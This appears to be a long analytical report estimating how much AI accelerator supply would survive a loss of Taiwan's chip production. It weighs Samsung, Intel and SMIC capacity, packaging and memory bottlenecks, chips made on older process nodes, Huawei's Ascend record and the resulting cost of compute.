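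Revenue gives a rough limit on what Samsung could contribute. In the second quarter of 2026, its foundry revenue was about a twelfth of TSMC's, and high-performance computing brought in 66% of TSMC's revenue, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Samsung's entire foundry business therefore earned about 12% as much as TSMC earned from high-performance computing. Some of Samsung's revenue comes from older nodes that can't make modern accelerators, but Samsung may also charge less per wafer, which would make its share of physical output higher than its share of revenue.

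Accelerator designers would also need time to adapt their chips to Samsung's process. Wei told investors in July that it takes about five years to learn a foundry's technology, test it, prepare capacity and reach high volume. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and his figure includes building new capacity, which a customer moving to an existing fab could skip. But Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* also says that getting a chip to work on a new process takes years. In an emergency, companies would assign more engineers and accept a slower chip, but Samsung would probably still make few additional accelerators in the first year.

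Intel makes its newest chips on its 18A process in Arizona. Jacobs reports that the US government holds a 10% stake in the company and that Nvidia has agreed to invest $5 billion in it. Intel would therefore have political support and at least one interested customer. It is unclear how many wafers Intel could spare, since it uses most of its advanced capacity for its own processors. Outside designers would also have to redesign their chips for Intel's process, as they would for Samsung's. Intel's packaging lines would probably help sooner than its fabs.

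### China's SMIC

SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes the Ascend accelerators that Huawei designs. Western buyers could not count on SMIC for supply because China already has too few accelerators for its own companies and US restrictions limit exports to China. Sales would be even less likely if a conflict over Taiwan caused the disruption.

Its contribution to world supply is also small. Huawei produced roughly 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, according to the news site Domino Theory, which also reports that Huawei is unlikely to match Nvidia's H200 before late 2027. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 but more memory. Even if every Ascend chip had matched an H100, together they would have been only about 1.5% of the compute sold that year.

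SMIC would struggle to expand quickly because it lacks EUV machines, without which it cannot get consistently high yields below 7 nm. The estimates of f below exclude SMIC because they cover the supply available to American and allied AI developers. For Chinese developers, SMIC would be the main source of new chips.

### Packaging and memory

In December 2026, wafers from Arizona were still going to Taiwan for advanced packaging, according to Mint. They also go there for testing, according to Stratechery. AMD's server processors and Apple's phone chips need simpler kinds of packaging, which more companies can do.

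TSMC plans two advanced packaging plants in Arizona, but in January 2026 it was still applying for a permit to build one, according to a transcript of its investor call posted on SemiWiki. Wei said on the same call that a new fab takes two to three years to build. A packaging plant is simpler, but one that began construction in 2026 would probably not open before 2028. Amkor broke ground on its own Arizona packaging campus in October 2025 and planned to start production there in early 2028. American packaging plants would therefore help little in the first year of a disruption in 2026 or 2027.

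Some packaging capacity already exists outside Taiwan. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia has used Amkor to package H200s intended for China. Intel's packaging method, EMIB, connects neighbouring chips with small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of a full interposer underneath all of them. Google and Amazon are adopting it for some of their accelerators. Wei said in July that he welcomed a newer version, EMIB-T, because a shortage of packaging capacity at TSMC was limiting his customers' growth.

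It is harder to tell how well these alternatives would work for the largest packages. In October, Wei claimed that no other company was mass-producing packages five times the area of a single lithography exposure. He was talking about competitors, so his claim deserves some scepticism, but Intel and Amkor do have less experience with packages of that size. A chip designed for CoWoS also needs changes before it can use EMIB.

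Nvidia's older H200 might therefore be the quickest accelerator to make without Taiwan. It uses a 4 nm process closely related to the one in Arizona, South Korean factories can supply its memory, and Amkor has already packaged it. Nvidia could probably restart production with little redesign. An H200 is less than half as fast as a Blackwell GPU, but it contains one large processor instead of two and needs a smaller package. If packaging area is the constraint, switching to the H200 might not greatly reduce the compute produced by each packaging line.

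Memory would be less of a problem at first. SK Hynix and Samsung would keep their South Korean factories but lose most of their HBM customers, because TSMC could no longer make the processors that go beside it. Micron would lose part of its output, because it makes much of its memory in Taiwan. The main weak point is the base die, a logic chip at the bottom of each HBM stack. Memory makers make their own base dies for HBM3E, the generation that Blackwell uses, but SK Hynix buys base dies for the newer HBM4 from TSMC.

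This dependence could grow. DonanımHaber's *AMD'den Samsung'a büyük sipariş* relays a Korean newspaper report that Nvidia has asked all three memory makers to have TSMC produce the base dies for a custom memory Nvidia is developing. Samsung already sells its own 4 nm base dies and may offer them if TSMC runs short. Samsung's second fab in Taylor, Texas, will also make base dies for AMD and Nvidia, but only from 2030, according to TradingPedia's *Samsung 2nd Texas Fab Tapped for AMD, Nvidia HBM Supply* (2026). A disruption in 2027 or 2028 would therefore hurt Rubin's memory supply more than Blackwell's.

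Substrates and server assembly would probably not limit output in the first year. Losing Taiwanese substrate makers would reduce supply, but Japanese plants could make enough substrates for many more accelerators than the packaging lines could finish. Hon Hai and other Taiwanese server makers have plants in North America. Servers would more likely lack switches and network chips, which mostly come from TSMC.

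### How much capacity is idle?

Very little advanced capacity was idle in 2026. Wei joked to customers in December that he had no more wafers to share with them, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, asked him for more a few minutes later. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC's 3 nm lines to run above 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of the year. They also found that TSMC could not just add machines, because it had run out of cleanroom space. The machines were scarce too, and Wang (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, quotes Wei as saying that supply restrictions "are everywhere".

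Most of this evidence is about TSMC's lines in Taiwan, which a disruption would remove anyway. f depends on whether other companies have idle lines, and the evidence on that is thinner. According to 서, Samsung said in July that demand for its advanced processes was growing faster than its capacity. Its orders for 2 nm chips more than doubled in a year. TradingPedia reports that customers had booked all of the second Taylor fab's output before construction began, four years ahead of production. These reports suggest that Samsung's order book was full, but they don't show how much of its existing capacity was in use.

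A fab running at full capacity could still make more accelerators by making fewer other chips. TSMC is already doing this. Chiam and colleagues expect AI's share of its 3 nm wafers to rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027. They calculate that moving a quarter of the smartphone wafers to AI would have allowed about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs in 2026, or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7 chips.

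The Rubin figure works out to only six GPUs per wafer, compared with 24 Blackwells in the example above. Low early yields and wafers set aside for Rubin's companion processors and switches might each explain part of the gap. If Arizona got only six Blackwells per wafer, its ceiling would drop from 29% of former deliveries to about 7%. The 22% from the wafer comparison is probably the better estimate, because that comparison already includes companion chips on both sides.

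After a disruption, the easiest wafers to divert to AI accelerators would be those Apple and AMD buy in Arizona, because the fab already runs the right process and Nvidia already has a design for it. But Apple would have lost most of its other chips and would fight to keep these. AI developers also need some of AMD's output, since data centres run on conventional processors as well as accelerators. Who got the wafers would depend on what each buyer would pay and whether the US government intervened. Switching all of these wafers to accelerators seems unlikely, but switching half seems achievable, because accelerators earn far more per wafer than phone chips.

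Diverting Samsung's or Intel's wafers would take longer because the chips would have to be redesigned. A company that began redesigning on the first day of the disruption would compete for Samsung's production lines with phone makers that had begun the same day.

Memory makers could switch production in a similar way, though less efficiently. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% cut in consumer device shipments would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, measured in bits. But HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit, so the same wafers would meet only about a quarter of that demand. The extra HBM would help in today's shortage but would hardly matter after the loss of Taiwan, because there would be too few processors to use it.

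### Do the other fabs depend on Taiwan?

The evidence that Samsung and Intel need Taiwanese inputs to make wafers is weak. If they did, they could replace even less of Taiwan's lost production than their nominal capacity suggests. Their main machines and many of their chemicals come from the Netherlands, the United States and Japan. 서 reports that Samsung is setting up its Taylor factory by transferring the 2 nm process it developed in South Korea. Intel developed 18A in the United States.

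Intel and Samsung depend more on Taiwan further down the supply chain. Intel buys chips for some of its PC processors from TSMC. According to the Taipei Times, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in June 2026 that the company would continue to outsource advanced chips to TSMC. Intel's fabs could keep running without those chips, but Intel would want to replace them using its own wafers, which would leave fewer for AI companies. Samsung's accelerator customers would still need network chips, some substrates and perhaps base dies from Taiwan.

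TSMC's overseas fabs depend on Taiwan much more. Their process recipes come from TSMC's research centre in Hsinchu, and experienced Taiwanese engineers helped start up the Arizona fab. New chip designs would need new masks, many of which TSMC makes in Taiwan. The existing Blackwell masks would still work, so the fabs could keep making current designs for a while.

Production outside Taiwan would also depend on the kind of disruption. During a blockade that left communications open, engineers in Taiwan could still help staff in Arizona solve production problems remotely. If a war destroyed the Taiwanese fabs and their engineers couldn't be reached, yields overseas might fall and the next Arizona fab might open late. Engineers who managed to leave Taiwan could have the opposite effect, since TSMC's foreign fabs would be an obvious place for them to work.

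### Estimates of f

The table compares surviving supply with deliveries just before a disruption at the end of 2026, so f = 0.2 means a fifth of the earlier annual supply. It excludes chips already in transit. It covers only wafers and packaging because memory, substrates and assembly are unlikely to be scarcer than both.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six months: wafers | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
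| First six months: packaging | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| **f at once** | **0.01** | **0.04** | **0.10** |
| After two years: wafers | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| After two years: packaging | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| **f after two years** | **0.05** | **0.20** | **0.40** |

The wafer figures for the first six months are based on the 10% of advanced chips made outside Taiwan today. Fabs could not raise this share much in that time, because a wafer takes months to produce and fabs in Arizona would first have to finish their Apple and AMD orders. The low case assumes that half of the wafers made outside Taiwan are unsuitable for accelerators.

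By the end of 2028, TSMC's overseas fabs could be making around 50,000 advanced wafers a month: 20,000 from the first Arizona fab, 25,000 from the second, and a few thousand from the third and from Japan. In the middle case, AI gets half of these and about 6,000 from Samsung and Intel, for a total of 31,000, or roughly 35% of the 90,000 a month that AI used before the disruption. In the high case, AI gets four-fifths of TSMC's overseas wafers and 14,000 from the other two companies. In the low case, the new fabs fail to ramp up without help from Taiwan, and AI gets about two-thirds of the first Arizona fab's output.

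The packaging figures are much less certain, because they are based on scattered deals and announced plants instead of a count of capacity. The middle case requires the equivalent of 5,000 packaging wafers a month at first and 25,000 after two years, compared with TSMC's target of 125,000. Intel and Amkor would have to expand very quickly to reach 25,000, but they would have every major chip designer as a customer and probably government money.

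If packaging were no longer the constraint, f in the middle case would reach 0.35 after two years instead of 0.20. Another packaging line outside Taiwan, built before a disruption, would therefore add more to surviving supply than another fab would.

These values can be used in the formula for the stock, assuming that 10% of chips fail each year and that f rises steadily between the two dates. After two years, the world's stock of accelerators would be about 12% smaller than at the start in the low case, 5% larger in the middle case and 29% larger in the high case. Without a disruption, the stock would have grown 2.5-fold a year, to more than six times its starting size.

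## Making AI chips on older processes

After a disruption, packaging would be the first limit on the supply of accelerators, and leading-edge wafers would be the second. Fabs outside Taiwan run many older lines, and some chip designers would try to use them. An accelerator made on an older node does less arithmetic and uses more electricity for each operation. How much worse it would be depends on how much past progress came from newer nodes rather than better designs, because engineers can take a better design to an old fab.

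### Density, energy and speed

According to Epoch AI, N3P, the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin, fits 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, while N+3, a 7 nm-class process and the best that SMIC runs in volume, fits 113 million. A bigger die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) could not make up the difference, because lithography machines can't expose much more than about 850 mm² at once and leading accelerators are already close to that size. A designer moving from N3P to N+3 would have to drop about half of the arithmetic units or spread them over twice as many dies.

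Each operation also takes more energy on an older process. A transistor switches by charging and discharging a capacitance C at a voltage V, which takes energy in proportion to CV². Older transistors and their wiring have a larger capacitance and often need a higher voltage. Foundries have typically advertised about 30% less power at the same speed for each step from 7 nm to 5 nm to 3 nm. Moving back one step therefore takes about 1.4 times the energy, and moving back two takes about twice the energy. A whole server's energy use would rise by a smaller factor, because moving the processor to an older node doesn't make the memory and network links less efficient.

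Clock speed differs least between older and newer processes. Nvidia's V100, a 12 nm chip from 2017, runs at up to about 1.5 GHz, and its 7 nm successor, the A100, runs at about 1.4 GHz. Nvidia used the newer process to add arithmetic units instead of raising the clock speed. Lowering a chip's voltage by a tenth saves about a fifth of the energy per operation but makes the circuits switch more slowly. After a disruption, wafers would be scarcer than electricity, so operators would want to run their chips fast and accept the higher power use.

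| From 3 nm back to | Transistors per area | Energy per operation | Arithmetic per chip, same area and clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 4 nm (one node) | About two-thirds | 1.4 times | About two-thirds |
| 7 nm (two nodes) | About half | 2 times | About half |
| 16 or 12 nm (three nodes) | About a fifth | 4–5 times | About a fifth |

These values are rough, especially in the last row. The step from 7 nm to 12 nm is larger than the others because it skips a short-lived 10 nm generation.

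### Gains that survive the move

Nvidia's last two generations show how much a designer can gain without a new node. The H100 and Blackwell use closely related 4 nm processes. According to Epoch AI, the H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, while the B300, the best Blackwell GPU, does 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second. That is almost seven times as many, or 3.4 times as many per die, because the B300 has two dies and the H100 has one.

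Much of that gain comes from lower precision. Multipliers for short numbers need far fewer transistors than those for long numbers, so more multipliers fit on a die. Short numbers also take up less memory. A model with 70 billion parameters can need 140 GB at 16 bits but only 35 GB at 4 bits, according to CNews' *Китай смеется над санкциями США. Huawei выпустила новый ИИ-чип* (2026). Lower precision loses some accuracy, and rounding harms training more than inference.

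A chip that lacks the newest number formats can still get part of this benefit. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with 8-bit whole numbers on Huawei chips that have no 8-bit floating-point hardware. The model scored about as well as DeepSeek's official version on 16 benchmarks.

Software improvements also carry over to chips made on an older node. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, measured the output of Nvidia's B200, another Blackwell GPU, running a newly released model. Within six weeks, output rose from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens (word fragments) per second per megawatt on the same hardware. This 1.7-fold gain is larger than the energy saving from advancing one node, but engineers could not repeat it every six weeks because the code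 was untuned at the start.

Memory and networking improve mostly independently of the processor's node. South Korean factories could supply fast HBM for a 7 nm processor as well as for a 3 nm one, if someone designed a matching memory interface for the older process.

### Real accelerators compared

| Chip | Node and foundry | 16-bit TFLOPS | 8-bit trillion operations per second | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Watts |
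|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 12 nm, TSMC | 125 | – | 0.9 | 300 |
| Groq's first chip | 14 nm, GlobalFoundries | 190 | 750 | 80, on the chip itself | About 300 |
| Nvidia A40 | 8 nm, Samsung | 150 | 300 | 0.7 | 300 |
| Nvidia A100 | 7 nm, TSMC | 312 | 624 | 2.0 | 400 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 7 nm, mostly TSMC | 780 | 1,500 | 3.2 | About 1,500 with its share of the system |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | N+3, SMIC | – | 1,000 | 1.4–1.6 | 600 |
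| Nvidia H100 | 4 nm, TSMC | 989 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 700 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, in a 72-GPU rack | 4 nm, TSMC | 2,500 | 5,000 | 8 | About 1,200 |

The figures in the rows for the V100, A100, A40 and Groq chip, and the wattages of all the Nvidia chips, are rounded from commonly quoted ratings. They are accurate enough for ratios but not for fine comparisons. The 16-bit rates for Blackwell and the 910C are system totals divided by the number of chips.

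From the A100 to Blackwell, 16-bit arithmetic per watt rose about 2.7-fold. Moving ahead one process node accounts for a factor of about 1.4. The remaining factor of about 1.9 came from better circuits, a better balance of voltage and speed, and other design changes, so by this rough count design contributed more than the node did.

The A40 is evidence that Nvidia can use two foundries at once. Samsung made it on an 8 nm process, while TSMC made the A100, from the same Ampere generation, on a 7 nm process. The A40 does half as much 16-bit arithmetic as the A100 and uses three-quarters of the power. This comparison understates how good Samsung's process is, because the A40 has a smaller die, uses some of it for graphics, and has cheaper memory.

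Groq, an American chip designer, made a 14 nm chip that performs more 8-bit operations per second than Nvidia's 7 nm A100. The chip only does inference and keeps all its data in 230 MB of very fast on-die memory, so it needs neither HBM nor advanced packaging, which are the hardest inputs to obtain for most accelerators. But storing DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters at 8 bits each would fill about 2,900 of these chips, and handling users' requests would take additional memory.

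### Matching 100,000 Blackwell GPUs

A Blackwell rack of 72 GPUs performs 180,000 TFLOPS at 16-bit precision and draws 145 kW, according to Tom's Hardware. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would perform 250 million TFLOPS and draw about 200 MW. The table shows how many older chips would match the cluster's rated performance.

| Chip | Number needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (4 nm) | 100,000 | 200 MW |
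| Blackwell redesigned for 7 nm (hypothetical) | 150,000 | 290 MW |
| Ascend 910C (7 nm) | 320,000 | 470 MW |
| A100 (7 nm) | 800,000 | 650 MW |

The A100 figure assumes that a server with eight chips draws 6.5 kW. All four power figures leave out cooling and other building loads. Shan and colleagues put the full demand at about 2.17 kW per B200.

The number of A100s needed to match the Blackwells depends a lot on the task. If the Blackwells trained a model with 8-bit numbers while the A100s had to stay at 16 bits, matching them would take 1.6 million A100s and 1.3 GW of power. When a model generates an answer, memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic, and 400,000 A100s would have as much bandwidth as the Blackwells.

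A chip designed today for 7 nm would outperform the A100, which dates from 2020. The 910C, for example, is made on almost the same process as the A100 but does about 55% more 16-bit arithmetic per square millimetre. It also joins two dies in one package, giving it a combined die area of about 1,330 mm², against 826 mm² for the A100's single die.

A hypothetical 7 nm version of Blackwell gives an estimate of how well AI chips made on older processes could perform. The H100 has about 1.5 times as many transistors per area as the 7 nm A100, so Blackwell's design on 7 nm would keep about two-thirds of its arithmetic units. With fewer units but 1.4 times the energy per operation, the chip would draw about as much power as it does now. It would probably perform somewhat worse than this estimate, because engineers would have to rebuild the layout, the on-chip memory and the interfaces to HBM for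 slower transistors. They could keep all of the arithmetic units by using three dies instead of two, but that would take a larger package.

All of these older chips would compare less well with Rubin, which Nvidia claims delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. Still, the redesigned chip's disadvantage against Blackwell is far smaller than many people assume. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre on protecting Taiwan's chip industry, allow that training on older nodes could cost up to 10 or 20 times as much. An increase that large is plausible for old chips but less so for new designs made on old nodes.

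### Joining many weaker chips

A cluster of weaker chips can match the Blackwell cluster's total rated arithmetic and still train models more slowly. In training, thousands of chips each process part of the data, then exchange results before the next step. Suppose the Blackwell cluster calculates for 10 seconds and communicates for 1 second per step. The weaker cluster would also calculate for 10 seconds, but if its slower links stretched communication to 4 seconds, each step would take 14 seconds instead of 11. To match the Blackwells, it would have to finish calculating in 7 seconds, which would take 43% more chips. Even an unlimited number of chips could not get a step below 4 seconds unless engineers found a way to communicate and calculate at the same time.

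The usual remedy is to keep the heaviest traffic inside a group of chips with very fast links. In Nvidia's racks, each of the 72 GPUs can send 900 GB per second to the others, but only 100 GB per second to GPUs in other racks. It takes a larger group of weaker chips to do the same work. Huawei's next system will connect 8,192 chips, but Epoch AI points out that they can't all communicate at full speed at once. Data between distant chips will pass through shared links that can become congested. Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how severe the congestion would be.

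A cluster's failure rate rises in proportion to its number of chips. Meta's H100s had about one GPU-related failure per chip every nine years. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure every 47 minutes, and one of 800,000 every six minutes. If every failure stopped the whole training run and erased ten minutes of work, the smaller cluster would lose about a fifth of its time and the larger one would make no progress. Operators can avoid this by keeping spare chips ready and letting unaffected groups of chips continue, but that becomes harder as a run grows. A laboratory could also use its weaker chips for inference and smaller experiments, which take up most of its compute and don't need a single giant cluster.

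Memory and packaging would probably be the biggest obstacles after a disruption. An A100 with 80 GB of memory uses five HBM stacks and a Blackwell uses eight, so 800,000 A100s would need 4 million stacks, while 100,000 Blackwells would need 800,000. The A100s would also need eight times as many packages, though smaller ones. As long as packaging was the scarcest input, using it for old designs would reduce the world's supply of new compute. Even a modern 7 nm design would need about 50% more packages than Blackwell for the same arithmetic.

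Older nodes would therefore be most useful for chips that avoid advanced packaging. These chips would use ordinary memory, which sits on a circuit board or a simpler package and has lower bandwidth than HBM. Such memory suits prefill, the first stage of inference, because the model does a lot of arithmetic for every byte it fetches while reading the prompt. It is much less suitable for decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) consider it unsuitable for serving leading models at scale and for modern reinforcement learning, in which the model has to write many answers during training. A laboratory could still use these chips for prefill and save its HBM chips for everything else.

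Nvidia could do this without an older node. Its RTX Pro 6000, a 4 nm Blackwell chip with ordinary graphics memory, does about 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, 30% as many as each die of the B300. In the middle case, surviving wafers would allow f = 0.10 right after a disruption, but packaging would limit it to 0.04. Using the leftover wafers for chips like the RTX Pro 6000 would raise f to almost 0.06, although the extra compute would suit only some kinds of work.

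### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei has had to build AI systems with chips from older nodes because US export controls bar it from using TSMC's newest fabs and prevent SMIC from getting EUV machines. Its record is the best real test of making AI chips on older processes, but its early chips relied heavily on foreign parts. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, report that every Ascend 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had examined contained TSMC dies. Huawei had bought about $500 million of wafers through the company Sophgo, enough for 2.9 million dies.

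The 910C also used foreign memory. TechInsights found HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix in several samples, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks, mostly in the last months before US controls took effect. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. The 910C is therefore weak evidence about what SMIC can make, although it is good evidence about what a 7 nm chip can do.

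The earlier Ascend 910B is weak evidence of how a design changes when it moves to a worse fab. Tom's Hardware reported that the 910B, allegedly made by SMIC, had fewer cores than the original TSMC-made Ascend 910, which had 32. But the 910Bs that investigators later examined contained TSMC dies, so SMIC's process can't explain the difference in those chips.

### How well a large cluster works

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of the 910C chips across 16 racks. It uses five times as many chips as Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell rack to deliver 300,000 TFLOPS at 16 bits, compared with Nvidia's 180,000. It also draws 559 kW, compared with 145 kW, so it uses about 2.3 times as much energy per operation according to Tom's Hardware, or 2.5 times according to Patel and colleagues. The 910C's 7 nm node explains only part of this gap, because the system also needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which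 turn electrical signals into light. Nvidia dropped a similar 256-GPU design after 2022 because so many transceivers made it expensive, unreliable and power-hungry.

Zuo and colleagues report that the network's bandwidth between servers is less than 3% below its bandwidth within a server, and that going between servers adds less than a microsecond of delay. Such a network suits models like DeepSeek-R1, which have many specialised parts called experts and use only a few for each token. Huawei's software can spread the experts over 320 dies, with one on each.

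In Huawei's tests, each 910C generated 1,943 tokens per second while running DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek reported an average of 1,850 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The 7 nm 910C can thus roughly match the 4 nm H800 at inference. The comparison probably favors Huawei somewhat, because its engineers tuned their own benchmark while DeepSeek measured live customer traffic.

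Training has gone less well. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI blames Huawei's software, which is much less mature than Nvidia's. Nvidia would avoid this problem if it moved one of its own designs to an older node, because it could keep most of its software.

### What SMIC can make

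The Ascend 950, which Huawei began making in volume in early 2026, relies much more on SMIC. It does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as an H100 and about a third slower than the 910C. Huawei shrank the two dies from about 665 mm² each to about 400 mm², most likely because SMIC's yields on large dies are poor.

A standard formula shows why the smaller size helps. If defects fall randomly on a wafer, the share of dies without a defect is

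Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the area of a die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² die would have a yield of only 12%. The formula gives 18% for a 665 mm² die and 35% for a 400 mm² die. A wafer would therefore contain about 14 good dies of the larger size or 50 of the smaller one, and the smaller dies would provide twice as much working silicon in total.

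SMIC's actual yield isn't public. Tom's Hardware reports that its 7 nm-class process produces substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC's equivalent, and that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into finished Ascend chips, compared with about three months at TSMC. Slow production also slows improvement, because engineers wait longer to see whether a change worked. SMIC can clearly make small chips in large numbers. Huawei has shipped over 100 million products with its Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. But if all those products contained chips like the one in Epoch's example, the same wafers would have yielded only about 3 million dies of 800 mm².

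Huawei also gave the first version of the 950, the 950PR, slower memory. CNews describes the memory as Huawei's own HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to ordinary memory because a purported photograph shows the modules too far from the processor for HBM. The Atlas 350 card, which carries the 950PR, does 1,560 trillion 4-bit operations per second instead of the 2,000 trillion that Epoch AI lists for the chip. Huawei may be selling dies with their faulty parts switched off, which is common in the industry.

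Huawei's next AI chip, the Ascend 960, should be faster without a better process. *Чип Huawei Ascend 960 создали с опережением графика, он вдвое быстрее предшественника* (Jin, 2026) reports that it is ahead of schedule and twice as fast as the 950, and *Huawei Ascend 960* (Дорошенко) gives early 2027 as its release date. Epoch AI expects it to use the N+3 process again. If so, most of the improvement would have to come from larger dies or more dies per chip, which would use more wafers and reduce yields.

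### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei shipped about 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI also estimates about 800,000. Both figures look more credible than Domino Theory's 200,000 because they draw on detailed estimates of the dies and memory that Huawei had. A 910C does about four-fifths as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100. A 910B, which has one die instead of two, does about half as much as a 910C. If the other chips were all 910Bs, Huawei's 2025 shipments equalled about 580,000 H100s, or roughly 4% of the compute sold worldwide that year.

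For 2026, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports a plan for up to 1.6 million dies, enough for only 800,000 chips with two dies each. Even 1.5 million chips would not meet Chinese demand. Huawei has cancelled its plans to expand abroad with new AI chips because it can't supply enough at home, according to *Huawei не способна удовлетворить спрос даже внутри Китая* (2026).

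Memory limits Huawei's output more than wafers do. About 1.07 million of Epoch's 1.5 million chips are 950s. Making them would take about 3,600 wafers a month at 50 good dies per wafer, or 6% of the 60,000 a month that Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to be able to process at 7 nm and below in 2026. Tom's Hardware notes that phone chips and Cambricon's rival accelerators compete for the same wafers. Even so, SMIC could probably make many more Ascend dies if Huawei had the HBM to go with them. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

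Huawei's production figures are therefore a poor guide to what companies elsewhere could make on older nodes after losing Taiwan. Those companies would have plenty of HBM, their fabs could buy spare parts and EUV machines, and a well-established 7 nm or 8 nm line might have far fewer defects than SMIC's. But they would be short of packaging capacity and would have to switch in a hurry, while Huawei has had years to prepare and has a large stockpile of foreign parts.

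As a rough estimate, if fabs outside Taiwan and China devoted 30,000 wafers a month to chips like the Ascend 950, they would make 9 million chips a year at SMIC's assumed defect density. That is equivalent to 4.5 million H100s, or 10% of world deliveries just before a disruption at the end of 2026. With the lower defect density of a mature line, they might reach 25%. But 9 million chips would need half as many packages as those world deliveries would have needed if they had all been Blackwells. Packaging lines outside Taiwan could make far fewer than that in the first two years, so most of the extra chips would have to use ordinary memory and simple packages.

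## What computing power would cost

Losing Taiwan would make compute more expensive for two reasons. Chips from older process nodes do less arithmetic per dollar of hardware and per kilowatt-hour, so compute would cost more to produce. Buyers would also bid against one another for too few chips, which would push prices above the cost of production. A developer with enough money can cover the higher production cost and still get as much compute as before, but the price increase from scarcity mostly determines who gets the compute that exists.

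### The cost of an operation

The cost of an operation is everything an accelerator costs over its service life, divided by the useful work it does in that time:

cost per operation = (chip and system price + data-centre cost + electricity) ÷ useful operations

*How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives typical American costs of $10 million per megawatt for the building and 9 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, with about 11% extra power for cooling and other overhead. Its price for a Blackwell rack, $2.6 million or about $36,000 per GPU, looks too low, because Epoch AI's data on performance per dollar imply about $37,000 for the GPU alone. A reader also commented that ChinaTalk's totals come to $26 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia's chief executive talks of $40–60 billion.

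The table therefore uses $60,000 per GPU, including its share of the rack and network, or about $37 billion per gigawatt. The costs are based on the assumption that chips run at full power for five years and the building lasts 15, so each chip's total includes a third of the cost of its space. Each row shows the cost of matching one Blackwell's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | Number needed | Hardware | Building | Electricity | Total | Multiple |
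|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, 4 nm | 1 | $60,000 | $7,500 | $8,800 | $76,000 | 1 |
| Blackwell's design on 7 nm (hypothetical) | 1.5 | $90,000 | $10,800 | $12,800 | $114,000 | 1.5 |
| Blackwell's design on 12 nm (hypothetical) | 3.3 | $200,000 | $24,000 | $28,000 | $252,000 | 3.3 |
| A100, 7 nm, designed in 2020 | 8 | $168,000 | $24,000 | $28,000 | $220,000 | 2.9 |

If each chip achieves 40% of its rated speed, a Blackwell does about 1.6 × 10²³ operations in five years, at 48 cents per 10¹⁸ operations. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost $48 million on Blackwells, $72 million on the 7 nm version and $140 million on A100s. If the developer trained with 8-bit numbers, the Blackwell cost would fall to about $24 million, but the A100 cost would stay at $140 million because those chips would still have to use 16-bit numbers.

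The hypothetical chips are priced the same as a Blackwell because the silicon is a tiny part of that price. A 5 nm wafer cost about $17,000 in 2020 and a 7 nm wafer about $9,300. With 48 good processors per wafer and two per GPU, switching to 7 nm would save Nvidia roughly $320 per GPU, which sells for more than $30,000. Redesigning the chip would cost more, but even $1 billion of engineering spread over a million GPUs would add only $1,000 to each. The rest of the price covers memory, packaging, networking and Nvidia's profit, and a buyer who needs 1.5 times as many chips pays 1.5 times as much for all of these.

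A lower profit margin would change the total costs much more than the ratios between them. Google buys its accelerators from manufacturing partners instead of paying Nvidia's prices. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 Google's TPU v6e gave over three times as much performance per dollar as a GB200, a type of Blackwell. If the hardware in the table cost a third as much, the 7 nm version of Blackwell would still cost about 1.5 times as much per operation as Blackwell itself, because it needs about 1.5 times as much of everything.

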